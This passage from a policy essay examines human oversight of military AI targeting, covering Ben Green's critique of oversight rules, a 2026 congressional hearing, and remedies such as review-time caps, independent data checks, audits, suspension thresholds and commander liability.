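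Anthropic kept to its terms, but it had little power as a supplier because the government could turn to competitors, as it had when Google left Project Maven. On the night of the ban, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the contract protected similar limits by tying use to existing law and policy, including Directive 3000.09 as it then stood. A company's refusal, like a soldier's, stops little when somebody else can do the work, though Anthropic's did make the terms a public issue.

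Anthropic's limits would also not have addressed most of the problem described here. Officers formally approved the targets in Iran, so Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon. A supplier that wanted to protect the officers' judgement would have needed a different clause, such as one requiring a minimum review for each target. Neither side was publicly arguing about such a clause.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

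Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argued that rules like these can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, mostly civilian. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some required that staff have discretion to overrule the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human input.

1. These policies assume that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions.
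2. The evidence suggests that they can't do so reliably, because they defer to bad advice, overrule good advice and have difficulty judging which is which.
3. The policies therefore do not protect people from faulty algorithms.
4. They nevertheless make those algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to justify, and vendors and officials can blame the front-line worker when something goes wrong.

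Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The second step is too broad. It applies to reviewers who see only the data the system used, but the police in London and West Fargo show that people can oversee some systems when they look for other evidence. Green is therefore too pessimistic, but his remedy is still needed, because somebody has to find out before an agency buys a system whether people can oversee it.

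A second reply is that a weak rule may be better than none. The Kentucky judge who let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed could point to a departmental policy that the detective had allegedly broken. Without that policy, the detective could more easily have said that he followed normal practice. Green would answer that the department might never have bought the software without the promise of human review. That is plausible for a city council that has to defend its purchases, but less so for an army at war, which would probably buy the software anyway.

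Green's remedy is also difficult to apply to targeting. A legislature can't publicly debate a classified system's error rate, and a committee that meets in secret can become a rubber stamp too. Agencies could still carry out the first half of his proposal privately by gathering evidence that oversight works. Spatola says civilian agencies tend to measure speed and productivity but not whether their staff are becoming less vigilant.

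### The September 2026 hearing

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission cannot send bills to the House. According to Military Times, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told it that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and check whether operators could actually interrupt the system.

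The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had very little time, but he saw the man's panic, which a report of two armed men firing from a car would have left out. The case is a better argument for giving people independent information than for giving them more time. A targeting officer far from the scene, unlike Ellison, would not see the man's face or risk being shot.

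Other witnesses cautioned against blaming the software for everything. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, noted that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, and said that if commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a limit that people set. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought a system's degree of autonomy matters less than how it fails in a given environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. Such audits are hard because statistical systems can produce very different outputs from slightly different inputs.

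Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon state in its annual report on civilian casualties whether AI contributed to an incident, which the law does not now require. Feldstein wanted the Pentagon to check after strikes whether its systems had identified the right targets. Neither proposal would slow strikes, but both depend on staff who investigate civilian harm. In May the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department was losing or reassigning these staff and had ended funding for the platform that held their data.

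### Institutional remedies

A cap on approvals would give reviewers a minimum amount of time for each one. American laboratories already have such a cap for people who check cervical smear slides for cancer cells. After newspapers reported in 1987 that overworked screeners were missing cancers, Congress passed a law under which nobody may examine more than 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. That allows nearly five minutes per slide. When a machine picks out the areas to inspect and the screener looks only at those, the slide counts as half a slide toward the limit. Laboratories must also check the quality of the work by re-examining at least a tenth of the slides a screener has passed as normal.

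No army appears to have published such a cap for targeting. At one nomination per reviewer per hour, the cell described earlier would need to grow from 20 to about 84 people to approve 1,000 targets a day. Their salaries would add very little to the cost of a campaign that uses cruise missiles at around $2 million each, but trained analysts may be hard to find at short notice. The cap would also need an exception for incoming missiles, and perhaps for targets about to disappear, and commanders would be tempted to widen the exception.

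More time does not expose errors in shared data, so an army would have to combine the cap with an independent data check. The software would not forward a nomination until someone had recorded a second source, with its date, that did not derive from the first. This would take analysts' time, and the army would have to let some real targets go because only one source supported them. Israel had such a rule before the war in Gaza and reportedly relaxed it from two human sources to one when the war began. The rule was weak because the people under pressure to produce targets could change it. A legislature or defence minister could reserve that power, but the army would lose some flexibility in an emergency. Software can do part of the checking. Under the new American doctrine, AI is expected to compare data from several platforms, but this helps only if the platforms did not all get their information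 from the same place.

Audits of logged decisions can reveal a pattern that no single reviewer sees, though they don't prevent the first mistake. The log would need to record the software's score, what the reviewer opened, how long she took and what she decided. Auditors would re-examine a random sample, including approvals that nobody had complained about. So far, militaries have mostly held inquiries after a disaster. War on the Rocks cites the 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed, and warns that this becomes impossible if nobody can follow how an AI system reached its nomination. The FBI's audits show that routine sampling is feasible and that compliance can improve while it is in place, but they missed the filter that nobody had classed as a search. The main problems are the staff required, the danger that an enemy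 obtains the logs, and the difficulty of establishing afterwards who was in a destroyed house.

An audit has little force unless somebody can act on it. An office outside the targeting chain could have the power to suspend a system, or one of its uses, when errors pass a fixed threshold. For example, commanders might tolerate an error rate of 1 per cent, and a second team might recheck 100 approved nominations each day before any strike. If four or more errors trigger a suspension, a system with a true error rate of 1 per cent will be stopped by chance about one day in fifty, and a system with a true error rate of 5 per cent will be stopped about three days in four.

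The Air Force used such a power over the Patriot batteries in 2003, but lost their missile defence as a result. A narrower suspension would sacrifice less. An army could stop striking people in their homes based on a score while its missile defences kept running, or require individual approval where a system had been acting unless someone stopped it. The June memorandum rules out giving this power to suppliers, but not to an office within the Pentagon.

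The last remedy is liability for those who set the pace of review. It is hard to hold a commander criminally liable for merely tolerating a known error rate, but disciplinary rules could be simpler. Before a campaign, the commander would sign a statement of how many nominations each reviewer would handle, what they would check, and how many errors she expected. If she ignored a warning or allowed less time than she had certified, she would answer for that decision even if a subordinate approved the fatal strike. Unlike "blank check" responsibility, this liability would attach to choices she controlled.

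European road haulage already has a duty of this kind. Lorry drivers have maximum driving hours, which a device in the cab records. The company is liable for its drivers' breaches, because legislators recognised that a tired driver is often following somebody else's schedule. It also may not pay drivers by distance if that would encourage dangerous driving. The duty would be harder to enforce on targeting commanders. Inspectors can stop a lorry and read the device, but a commander's superiors would control the investigation and may have ordered the pace themselves. Fear of punishment might also make commanders avoid learning their error rates, so the duty would have to include measuring them.
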